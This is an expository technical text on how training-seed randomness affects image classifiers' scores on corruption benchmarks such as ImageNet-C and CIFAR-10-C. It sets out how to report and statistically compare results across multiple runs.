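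Jordan attributes the chance differences between runs to a pattern in trained networks. Among images that 30 to 40% of runs label "cat", about 30 to 40% are cats. Whether a run labels an unclear image correctly is therefore a bit like a coin toss. Each run gets some of these images right and others wrong, so the total number correct changes little between runs.

### Why equal clean accuracy leaves corrupted accuracy open

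D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why networks that are equally good on clean images can differ on corrupted ones. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which of these models it returns.

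Suppose a network distinguishes frogs from trucks by two clues, outline and fine texture. Each clue is +1 for a frog and −1 for a truck, and the network adds them with weights a and 1 − a. In clean images the clues always agree, so the total for a frog is 1 whatever the value of a, and all such networks give the same correct answers. If pixelation reverses the texture clue, the total for a frog becomes a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. A network with a = 0.7 still classifies the frog correctly, but one with a = 0.3 gets it wrong.

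Some flaws make all runs fail together outside the training data, whereas underspecification makes them fail by different amounts. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with the case of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink improved accuracy on the held-out images, so any well-trained network would have learned to use it.

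### Fifty ResNet-50s and thirty BiT models

To measure how much results on corrupted images vary with the seed, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical code and data but different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much larger network already trained on Google's JFT-300M image collection. These copies started from the same pretrained weights but differed in both the fine-tuning seed and how the researchers set the initial values (all zero, uniform random or Gaussian, with ten runs of each), so slightly more than the seed changed.

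The table gives their results at severity level 5 of ImageNet-C. SD is the standard deviation across runs in percentage points. The "chance limit" is the largest SD possible if errors on different images are independent, as Jordan assumes. It equals √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is the mean accuracy as a fraction and N = 50,000 is the number of images.

| Test images | ResNet-50 mean (%) | SD | Chance limit | BiT mean (%) | SD | Chance limit |
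|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 86.2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Luck could account for all of the variation on clean images. On pixelated images, the ResNet-50s vary about 20 times as much as on clean ones and 13 times as much as luck alone would produce, so some of these networks really are better at recognising pixelated objects. If their accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks should be about 11 points apart. A paper based on one network could have reported 15% or 25% for the same method.

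The spread also depends on the model. Results vary most on pixelation for the ResNet-50s and on contrast for BiT. Part of the reason may be that the ResNet-50s get only 9% of low-contrast images right, which leaves little room for a bad seed to lower the score. A tester can't assume that one network's spread applies to another. BiT's results also show that pretraining on a huge collection of images does not remove the variation across seeds.

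Clean accuracy did not predict which network would do best on corrupted images. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy on each corruption, and between accuracy on one corruption and another. None was clearly different from zero. With 50 networks, a true correlation of about 0.25 could easily go unnoticed, so a slight link is still possible. But Jordan's work gives a good reason to expect almost none. If differences in clean accuracy between seeds are nearly all luck with particular images, they reveal almost nothing about a network's quality.

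Most of the accuracy lost to corruption is lost whatever the seed. An average ResNet-50 loses 56 points when the images are heavily pixelated, and even one trained with a very lucky seed would lose about 50. The seed matters mainly when comparing two methods that differ by a few points. The table covers only four corruptions at the highest severity level, none of them noise, so it doesn't show how much seeds matter for mild corruption or for the noise tests that are popular on CIFAR.

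### Lucky seeds on shifted test sets

Jordan's results show that Jordan's argument that seeds hardly matter does not extend to test images that differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much they differed on five test sets beyond what chance would explain.

| Test set | Standard deviation of real differences (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
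| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs chosen to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings and positions) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (includes many sketch-like images) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

Jordan did not test a corruption set, but the spread D'Amour and colleagues report for pixelation, contrast and motion blur is well above what chance can explain. They also tested whether the spread on ObjectNet was larger than it would be if errors fell at random among the networks. It was larger for both the ResNet-50s (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001). On clean ImageNet images, the spread was about what random errors would produce.

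The reason shifted images bring out these differences is still unclear. Jordan points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues based on logistic regression, a very simple classifier. If a feature never appears in the training images, training leaves its weight close to the random starting value. If the feature then appears in a test image, each run responds to it differently. The blocky edges in a pixelated photograph could be such a feature, though nobody has shown that this is why the ResNet-50s differ.

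*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to check whether a seed that does well on one corruption test also does well on another. The paper proposes a training method that finds the filters in a network's early layers whose output changes least under corruption, and replaces the other filters with flipped and shuffled copies of these. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way with eight seeds and tested each network on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2-C, which applies corruptions to the new photographs of ImageNet-V2. The table gives accuracy in percent.

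| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 68.5 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 34.2 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| ImageNetV2-C | 25.8 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.9 |

Seeds 1 and 8 have the same clean accuracy but differ by 3.4 points on ImageNet-C. The eight networks rank in the same order on both corrupted sets, apart from one tie, even though the sets contain different photographs. Jordan found the opposite on clean images, where a network that scored well by chance lost its advantage on new images. An engineer who needs one good network could therefore train several and keep whichever does best on corrupted validation images. A researcher comparing two methods shouldn't select networks this way, because the method with more attempts would look better than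 it is.

Across seeds, the standard deviation is 0.14 points for clean accuracy but 1.0 on ImageNet-C, or 0.5 without seed 8, so Yang and colleagues' description of the variation as minimal is fair only for clean accuracy. Their main claim holds despite this variation, since all eight networks beat the 32.9% of an ordinary ResNet-18, but some of their smaller comparisons are not reliable. For example, they chose the flipping and shuffling because it scored 35.6% on ImageNet-C, against 35.5% for each of two alternatives, and a different seed could easily reverse a gap of 0.1 points.

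A standard deviation of 1.0 is surprisingly large for an average over many corruptions. If 15 corruptions each had a standard deviation of 2 points and varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. With this method, seeds that improve results on one corruption may therefore improve them on others too, unlike in D'Amour and colleagues' results. The method also makes random choices, which could add to the spread.

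### Certified robustness across ten seeds

The largest seed effects come from a different kind of test. A network is certifiably robust at an image x if a computer can prove that no small change to x would alter the network's answer. Formally, the proof must cover every image x′ for which

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x)$$

The double bars with ∞ mean the largest change to any one pixel value, and r is the limit on that change. The network's certified robustness is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

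Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading proof program on 100 images per network, for up to five minutes per image. They did the same for ten networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars.

| Data and limit r | Mean certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
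|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's argument covers certified robustness, and for MNIST they are clearly right. With 100 images, luck could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks' results on the two halves also had a correlation of at least 0.966. The evidence is weaker for Mars frost because most of the standard deviations are between 5 and 6 points, not far above that 5-point limit.

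Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the spread on MNIST. This is a good reason to distrust results from single runs, but it doesn't show that the improvements in those papers were luck, because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training. Researchers in this field often train networks specifically to make robustness proofs succeed, and those networks may vary less.

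Spreads this large might not appear in tests on common corruptions. One harmful change within the limit is enough to prevent a certificate, and a proof can also fail because the program runs out of time. Corruption accuracy depends on how the network handles one randomly corrupted copy of each image, and failures on a few unusual copies barely change the average.

The MNIST test also falls where certified robustness changes very fast, with the mean dropping by 59 points as r rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If a seed made a network slightly more sensitive, so that its proofs failed at values of r 0.001 smaller, its score would drop by about 30 points, which is roughly the reported standard deviation. Accuracy on common corruptions usually falls much more gradually with severity, but the same reasoning suggests that seeds could matter most at the severities where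 a network's accuracy is falling fastest.

### Seed spreads on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

Measurements like those of D'Amour and colleagues seem to be rare for CIFAR, even though training many networks takes far less compute there than on ImageNet. Papers from 2025 and 2026 tend to report either results by corruption type or the spread across seeds, but not both. *Robust-GCD* (2026), on sorting images into known and newly discovered classes, gives CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results for each corruption at level 5, each from a single run. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) gives error rates by corruption type with bootstrapped standard errors, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling existing results. If the resampling is over test images from one trained network, these standard errors don't include variation between seeds.

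Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the closest recent measurement on CIFAR-10-C in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*. They trained small transformers five times with each method and averaged accuracy over all 19 corruptions at each severity level. The table shows three of their five methods: an ordinary transformer, an older method that also estimates the network's uncertainty (SGPA), and their own main method (RFF-GPA).

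| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.5 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 1.0 | 63.7 ± 0.9 | 60.5 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 1.0 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| SGPA | 66.5 ± 2.3 | 61.3 ± 2.3 | 55.6 ± 2.4 | 53.0 ± 1.8 | 49.5 ± 1.4 | 44.1 ± 1.2 |
| RFF-GPA | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 70.2 ± 0.1 | 65.3 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 0.3 | 51.4 ± 0.2 |

The spread does not grow steadily with severity, and for SGPA it shrinks. This is consistent with the ImageNet results, because an average over 19 corruptions can be stable while individual corruptions vary a lot. These transformers are also much less accurate than a typical CIFAR-10 network, and the first two vary more on clean images than chance could explain with 10,000 test images (at most about 0.5 points). Their clean accuracy is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much variation corruption adds.

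The meaning of the ± values is also uncertain. Mahfoozi and colleagues label them as 95% confidence intervals in this comparison, but for four of the five methods, the same clean values appear in another table as standard deviations. With five runs, the two measures differ by only about a quarter, so the values still give a rough idea of the spread.

*Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026) uses ImageNet-C to test networks that have noise added to their internal values. It averages accuracy over three seeds, seven corruptions and five severity levels, and also reports results for each corruption. One version has an average accuracy of 38.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

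For CIFAR, a tester can at least calculate how much of the spread across seeds could be due to chance. For one corruption at one level, chance could explain a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, the same limit as for noise draws, or 0.3 points if accuracy is 90%. A much larger standard deviation would mean that the networks really differ in how they handle that corruption. Researchers who have already trained several networks per method, as Lim and colleagues did with five, could measure this for all 15 corruptions without further training.

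## How many seeds to run and how to report them

Training a method several times with different seeds gives an estimate of its average corruption accuracy and of how much a single network may differ from that average. Researchers who repeat training mostly use three or five runs. That is plenty for a score that barely changes between seeds, but if the score varies as much as accuracy on pixelated images can, five runs will reveal only differences of several points.

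### From trained networks to a reported result

The procedure is short:

1. Fix everything except the seed, including the training settings, the rule for when training stops, the corrupted images and the score.
2. Choose the number of runs, n, before seeing any results.
3. Train n networks with different seeds and record the seeds.
4. Test every network on the same corrupted images and compute one score for each.
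5. Report the mean of the n scores, their standard deviation, n, and what varied between runs.

A complete result might be written as "84.1 ± 0.6% on CIFAR-10-C (15 corruptions, five levels; mean and standard deviation of five runs with different initial weights, data order and augmentation)". With so few runs, a paper can also list every score in an appendix so that readers can calculate other statistics.

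### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

For scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the three usual measures of uncertainty are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{95\% interval}=\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The standard deviation s measures how much individual networks differ. More runs make the estimate of s more precise but don't tend to shrink it. The standard error (SE) is how far the mean of n runs typically falls from the average over all possible seeds, and it shrinks as n grows. The 95% confidence interval extends t standard errors either side of the mean. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, because fewer runs give a rougher estimate of s. If many testers repeated the whole experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average, provided scores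 roughly follow a bell curve.

Suppose five networks score 16.9, 18.3, 19.2, 21.0 and 23.1% on pixelated images. Their mean is 19.7% and their standard deviation is 2.4 points, the same spread D'Amour and colleagues measured for ResNet-50s. The standard error is 2.4/√5 = 1.07 points, so the 95% interval is 19.7 ± 3.0, or 16.7 to 22.7%.

If two methods have n runs each and the same standard deviation s across runs, the difference between their means is statistically significant at the 95% confidence level when it exceeds t·s·√(2/n). The value of t depends on the total number of runs and is 2.31 for five runs per method. The table gives the resulting thresholds in percentage points.

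| Runs per method | SE, s = 2.4 | 95% interval, s = 2.4 | Difference needed, s = 2.4 | 95% interval, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.39 | ± 6.0 | 5.4 | ± 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.07 | ± 3.0 | 3.5 | ± 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.76 | ± 1.7 | 2.3 | ± 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.54 | ± 1.1 | 1.5 | ± 0.05 |

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. With five runs each, intervals of ± 3.0 overlap until the means are 6.0 points apart, but a difference of 3.5 points is already enough.

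Methods with the same average can have different spreads. When Jordan removed data augmentation or 80% of the training images, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 87.5% in both cases, but removing augmentation gave 3.5 times as much variance between runs. Papers should therefore report s for each method. If the spreads look unequal, Welch's t-test is the safer choice because it doesn't assume they are equal.

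The formula for s also matters when n is small. Some software, including the Python library NumPy, divides by n instead of n − 1 by default. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a study of droplet shapes, trains every model with three seeds and notes that dividing by n − 1 then makes s 1.22 times as large. It counts a difference as significant only if the difference exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation (the combined spread of the two methods), and reports that several differences that looked decisive with one seed failed this test. With three runs each, two equally good methods would still pass about 7% of the time, slightly more than the usual 5%.

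### Choosing the number of runs

The differences in the table are the smallest that would stand out if a tester observed them. Detecting a real difference reliably takes more runs, because the observed difference also varies. If one method were truly 3.5 points better, an experiment with five runs each would miss it about half the time. A standard approximation for the number of runs per method is

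$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here σ is the true standard deviation across seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With σ = 2.4, detecting a 2-point difference takes 23 runs per method, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 91.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same calculation for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and gets similar numbers. With a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

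Since σ is usually unknown, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds and deciding on the smallest improvement worth detecting. A smaller pilot can estimate σ very poorly. If five runs give s = 2.4, the 95% interval for σ is 1.4 to 6.9, and the larger value would require over 20 times as many runs as the smaller one. The pilot also has to use the score that the paper will report, because different scores can vary by different amounts across seeds. Le and Cao's networks had almost identical clean accuracy, even though their certified robustness varied considerably.

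### Training seed, noise draw and test images

Chance affects a corruption score in three ways, and each has a different remedy.

| Source of chance | Typical size for one corruption at one level | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | About 0.1 points on clean ImageNet images, 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones | More training runs |
| Noise draw | At most 0.5 points with 10,000 images | More draws or more images |
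| Choice of test photographs | About 0.4 points at 80% accuracy on 10,000 images | More photographs |

The last figure is the standard error of a proportion, √(0.8 × 0.2/10,000) = 0.004. It describes how much one network's accuracy would vary across new sets of 10,000 similar photographs.

Testing one network on five noise draws is far cheaper than training five networks, but it doesn't measure the same thing. If a tester trains n networks and tests each on m fresh draws, the variance of the overall mean is

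$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{nm}$$

Extra draws per network reduce only the σ_draw term. If σ_seed = 2.4 and σ_draw = 0.2, five networks with one draw each give a standard error of 1.08 points, while one network with five draws gives 2.40. The five scores from the single network would differ by only about 0.2 points, so an interval computed from them alone would be ± 0.25, which is far too narrow. Pixelation involves no random numbers, so five tests of the same network would give identical scores and a standard deviation of zero.

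The choice of photographs needs separate treatment because nearly everyone tests on the same ones. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, distinguish how two methods compare on a particular test set from how they compare on photographs in general. More training runs make the first comparison more precise, but some uncertainty about the second remains with a single test set, however many runs the tester does.

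Testing two models on the same photographs reduces the uncertainty that the choice of photographs adds to the difference between their scores, because a hard image tends to lower both scores. Suppose two networks have nearly equal accuracy, and on 10% of 10,000 images one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of their difference is then about √(0.1/10,000), or 0.32 points, compared with 0.57 if each were tested on a separate set of the same size.

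### Fifteen corruptions from one network

A single trained network yields 15 corruption accuracies, all from the same weights and the same photographs. A lucky seed can raise many of them together, so they are not 15 independent measurements of the method.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives a formula for averages of correlated results, which also applies here. If k corruptions each have a standard deviation of s across seeds and an average correlation of ρ, their mean has variance

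$$\frac{s^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,s^2$$

With k = 15 and s = 2 points, a correlation of 0.2 raises the standard deviation of the mean from 0.5 points to 1.0, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 1.5.

Counting the corruptions on which a new method beats an old one has the same problem. If the new method wins on 13 of 15, a sign test gives a p-value below 0.01, but that p-value is valid only if the 15 comparisons are independent. With one network per method, the result may only mean that one of the two networks had a lucky seed. Dividing the standard deviation across corruptions by √15 is also wrong, because that spread mostly reflects differences in difficulty between corruptions. It is better to average the 15 accuracies for each network first, then report the mean and standard deviation of those averages across networks.

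### Which sources to vary, and a rule for declaring a winner

Changing the seed can vary several things at once. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured their effects separately in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, using five tasks: CIFAR-10 classification, labelling the pixels of photographs, two language tasks and predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to immune molecules. They varied the choice of training and test examples, augmentation, initial weights, dropout and data order one at a time, training 200 times for each. They also repeated the search for good training settings 20 times with each of three search methods.

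Redrawing the training and test examples caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order, and the search for settings caused about as much as either. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, found a similar pattern on tabular data such as house prices. With 50 seeds for each source of variation, splitting the data differently changed results more than retraining on the same split.

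Seeds may still matter for corruption tests despite these findings. Bouthillier and colleagues measured performance on examples similar to the training data, where seeds usually matter little. Redrawing the data also changed the test images, and they found that most of the resulting variation came from the limited number of test images. When two methods are tested on the same CIFAR-10-C files, much of the effect of which images were sampled is the same for both.

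"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible, using several splits of the data instead of one fixed test set, and taking the variation into account before concluding that one model is better. Holding a source fixed makes runs resemble each other, so their average can stay off target no matter how many there are. In the paper's experiments, averaging many runs that differed only in initial weights was never more reliable than averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except that search takes almost no extra compute, and it was much more reliable than varying only the initial weights on most tasks. A set of 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the search was repeated for each run.

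The published corruption files contain only the standard test images, so a tester using several splits would have to generate new corrupted images for each split and could not compare the results with earlier papers. For most CIFAR-10-C studies, the benefit of using several splits does not seem to justify these drawbacks.

Their rule for declaring a winner uses the probability that one run of method A beats one run of method B, estimated from k pairs of runs:

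$$P(A>B)=\frac{\text{number of pairs in which A scores higher}}{k}$$

The tester then finds a 95% interval by bootstrapping the pairs (many times over, drawing k pairs at random and allowing the same pair to be drawn more than once). A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. The first condition guards against luck and the second against trivial differences. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that the test needs 29 runs per method to keep the chance of missing a real advantage at the 0.75 level to 5%.

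In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. The new rule missed about 30% and gave false alarms 5% of the time. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gap of about two standard deviations missed about 90% because the required gap was fixed. A t-test avoids this problem by adjusting the required gap to the number of runs.

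The rule has two weaknesses for corruption tests. First, it is too easy to pass with very few runs. If A wins all three pairs, every bootstrap sample contains only wins, so the interval is exactly 1 to 1 and A passes, although equal methods would produce this result one time in eight. Second, the rule measures the importance of a gain relative to the spread of the scores. If scores are normally distributed, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations, which is 2.3 points when s is 2.4 but only 0.1 points when s is 0.1. Few users would care about a gain of 0.1 points, so papers should also report the difference in points.

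### Paired comparison by seed

In a paired comparison, the tester trains both methods with the same list of seeds and subtracts the scores seed by seed. The 95% interval for the mean difference d̄ is

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},\qquad s_d^2\approx s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_As_B$$

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the n differences and ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. Pairing helps if a seed that is good for A also tends to be good for B. (The appendix of *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, but for independent runs it is √(σ_A² + σ_B²). Two spreads of 2.4 combine to 3.4, not 4.8.)

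Pairing five runs helps only if the correlation between the paired scores is above about 0.3. Five pairs provide only five differences to estimate the spread from, so the critical value of t rises from 2.31 to 2.78. If the scores are uncorrelated and s is 2.4, a paired test needs a difference of 4.2 points, compared with 3.5 for an unpaired one. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing whenever in doubt, since it does no harm, but with only a handful of runs it can make a real difference harder to detect.

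There is little reason to expect such a high correlation between two methods trained from scratch. Jordan found that slightly changing a single weight was enough to make training runs diverge, and a new training method changes far more than one weight. Pairing is more likely to help when both methods start from the same trained networks, for example when one adds a noise filter or fine-tunes the networks a little further.

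Three paired seeds can leave even the direction of a small effect uncertain. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) built a classifier that processes a coarse version of an image and then selects regions to process in detail. They tested several versions on ImageNet-R, including one that also blurred the edges of wide regions. Over three seeds, accuracy averaged 85.267% with the blur and 85.167% without it, a mean difference of +0.100 points with a paired 95% interval from −0.622 to 0.822. The blur could therefore plausibly lower accuracy by half a point or raise it by three quarters of a point.

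In the single runs reported in the paper's main table, the version with blur was 0.77 points behind. Those runs used three graphics processors instead of one, so the comparison isn't exact, but a reader who saw only that table would have drawn a much firmer conclusion.

In the published blur comparison, the differences between paired runs had a spread of about 0.29 points, compared with the 0.40 expected for unrelated runs. Another comparison used the same three seeds to test the version without blur against a version that also learned when to stop selecting regions. Its paired interval ran from −1.786 to 1.719, about twice as wide as an ordinary unpaired interval would have been. The correlation between paired runs seems to be strongly positive in the first comparison and strongly negative in the second, which most likely means that three seeds are too few to estimate it.

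Li and colleagues also separate uncertainty about images from uncertainty about seeds. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the version that learned when to stop scored 0.212 points below the version without blur, with an interval from −0.404 to −0.020 for the difference. They computed the interval by resampling the images, so it applies only to these two trained networks.

### Claims that two methods are equal

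An interval that includes zero is not evidence that two methods are equally good. Li and colleagues say so about their own result, but papers often describe a method as "on par" with another because two or three runs showed no significant difference.

Knopov and Shvai describe the test needed to support a claim of equality. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as ±1 point, and claims equality only if the entire 90% interval for the difference lies within it. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each. For Li and colleagues' blur comparison, this interval would run from about −0.39 to 0.59, which would support equality within 0.6 points but not within 0.5.

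Knopov and Shvai apply the test to an earlier experiment by Knopov, in which two training methods differed by less than 0.006 on a detection score that runs from 0 to 1. With two runs per method, the experiment had about a 3% chance of confirming that the methods were equal to within a margin of 0.01. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs each. For a corruption score with σ = 2.4 and a margin of 2 points, the usual approximation gives about 25 runs per method.

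### Faults to look for

Some papers report the best seed instead of the average. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If s is 2.4 points, that is 2.8 points, and the best of ten runs is on average 3.7 points above the mean. Choosing the best training epoch by its score on the test images similarly raises the reported score. Li and colleagues do this but also publish the final-epoch results. One of their versions had an ImageNet accuracy of 82.282% at the best epoch and 80.896% at the last, a gap much larger than most of the differences between their versions.

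An unlabelled ± sign can mean three things. Suppose a paper reports 60 ± 1 from five runs. If the 1 is a standard deviation, the 95% interval is ± 1.2. If it is a standard error, the interval is ± 2.8. If it is already a 95% interval, the standard deviation is 0.8. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a set of course notes, also warns that papers report several kinds of "standard deviation". Leaving out the spread is worse, but *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) observes that recent papers often average over seeds without giving a variance.

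Comparing one run of an old method with the average of five runs of a new one gives weak evidence, because the random variation in the single run is not averaged out. If s is 2.4, the gap must exceed 2.78 × 2.4 × √(1 + 1/5) = 7.3 points to be distinguishable from chance, about twice as much as with five runs each. Researchers can easily miss this problem when they copy the old method's score from another paper.

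Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant makes false alarms more common. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between equal methods about 14% of the time. Testing many corruptions separately also makes false alarms more common. Li and colleagues compared one version with two others, and correcting for the two comparisons raised a p-value from 0.032 to 0.064. With 15 corruptions, the smallest p-value would have to be about 0.003 to remain significant after the same correction.

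Bootstrapping doesn't make up for having too few runs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that researchers often have one dataset and few seeds, while classical tests assume larger samples. It also notes that others have proposed the bootstrap for scores that aren't normally distributed. But resampling five scores with a standard deviation of 2.4 gives an interval of roughly ± 1.9, compared with ± 3.0 from the t formula. The bootstrap interval is narrower only because it doesn't account for how poorly five runs determine the spread.

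### Single runs and conference rules

The main argument for single runs is that repeated training takes a lot of computing time. One of Li and colleagues' ImageNet versions took about 210 GPU-hours to train, so training two such versions five times each would take about 2,100 GPU-hours. They repeated training on smaller datasets but reported single runs on ImageNet. Lim and colleagues similarly used five seeds only on CIFAR.

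For clean accuracy, a single run is often good enough, because fully trained networks differ little in real quality. For two-class problems, Jordan also shows how to estimate the variance across seeds without repeated runs, as about the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. At 5% error on 10,000 images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points, but the estimate fails on shifted images.

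A single run of each model on a corruption test can still support a large difference. If earlier repeated runs suggest that σ is about 2.4 points, two single runs must differ by about 6.7 points to stand out from the variation between seeds, so a 10-point gain would be convincing but a 3-point gain would not. Researchers with enough compute for only one large run could repeat a smaller version of the experiment to estimate σ roughly, though the spread may differ in the large model. Small networks train on CIFAR in minutes or less, so limited compute is a weak reason to run only one seed there.

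Conference rules require clear reporting but let researchers choose the number of runs. The paper checklist of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to say whether their paper gives error bars or other information about statistical significance for its main claims. Authors who answer yes should state what varied, how they calculated the error bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may answer no if they give a good reason, and the checklist gives the example that error bars would take too much computation. A paper is rejected without review if it omits the checklist, but generally not if its authors answer no.

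The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025), whose wording the AAAI conference also uses, calls for the number of runs behind each result, a measure of variation and an appropriate statistical test. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* had already called for the first two. The 2025 checklist's example of a test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, is poorly suited to the small number of runs common in practice. With five pairs of runs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so it cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level, however large the difference.

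Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, thinks it reasonable to ask whether a result is stable across seeds, but criticises how the wording of the NeurIPS rules grew in 2023 and 2024, calling it "statistics creep". The objection has some merit, because readers may still learn little from a correctly labelled error bar based on three runs. For corruption scores, though, the most useful details are also the easiest to report: how many networks the researchers trained, what differed between them and how far apart their scores were.

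## Measuring robustness to corruptions the model was not trained on

A corruption test should show how well a classifier handles kinds of distortion it was not trained on. If the training images had the same kinds of distortion as the test images, the score can mislead, even when it is averaged over many trained networks. Data augmentation makes robustness to unfamiliar distortions hard to judge, because many popular augmentations resemble corruptions in the benchmark.

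### The 2019 rule on training and tuning

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted their benchmark to measure performance on corruptions the model was not trained on. People handle new corruptions well and can easily recognise objects under a photo filter they have never seen. Under the protocol, researchers can train on the ImageNet training images and any other training sets, using ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, as well as distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. Researchers can use the benchmark's four extra corruptions to choose a method's settings.

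The 15 main corruptions represent the many distortions that a camera or a network connection might produce. If a model trains on those 15, its score measures only how well it learned them, and it may be no better on other distortions. The improvement can be very narrow. For example, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained model lost most of its advantage on noise once light JPEG compression had altered the test images.

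The rule is too simple because it depends only on whether a test corruption was in the training data. It allows training on uniform noise, which closely resembles the Gaussian noise in the test.

### Degrees of being unseen

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has trained on white noise with σ up to 0.10. Test corruptions then range from familiar to new:

1. White noise with σ = 0.10 is the same noise at the same strength.
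2. White noise with σ = 0.20 is the same noise, but stronger.
3. Salt-and-pepper noise is another noise.
4. Fog belongs to another category.

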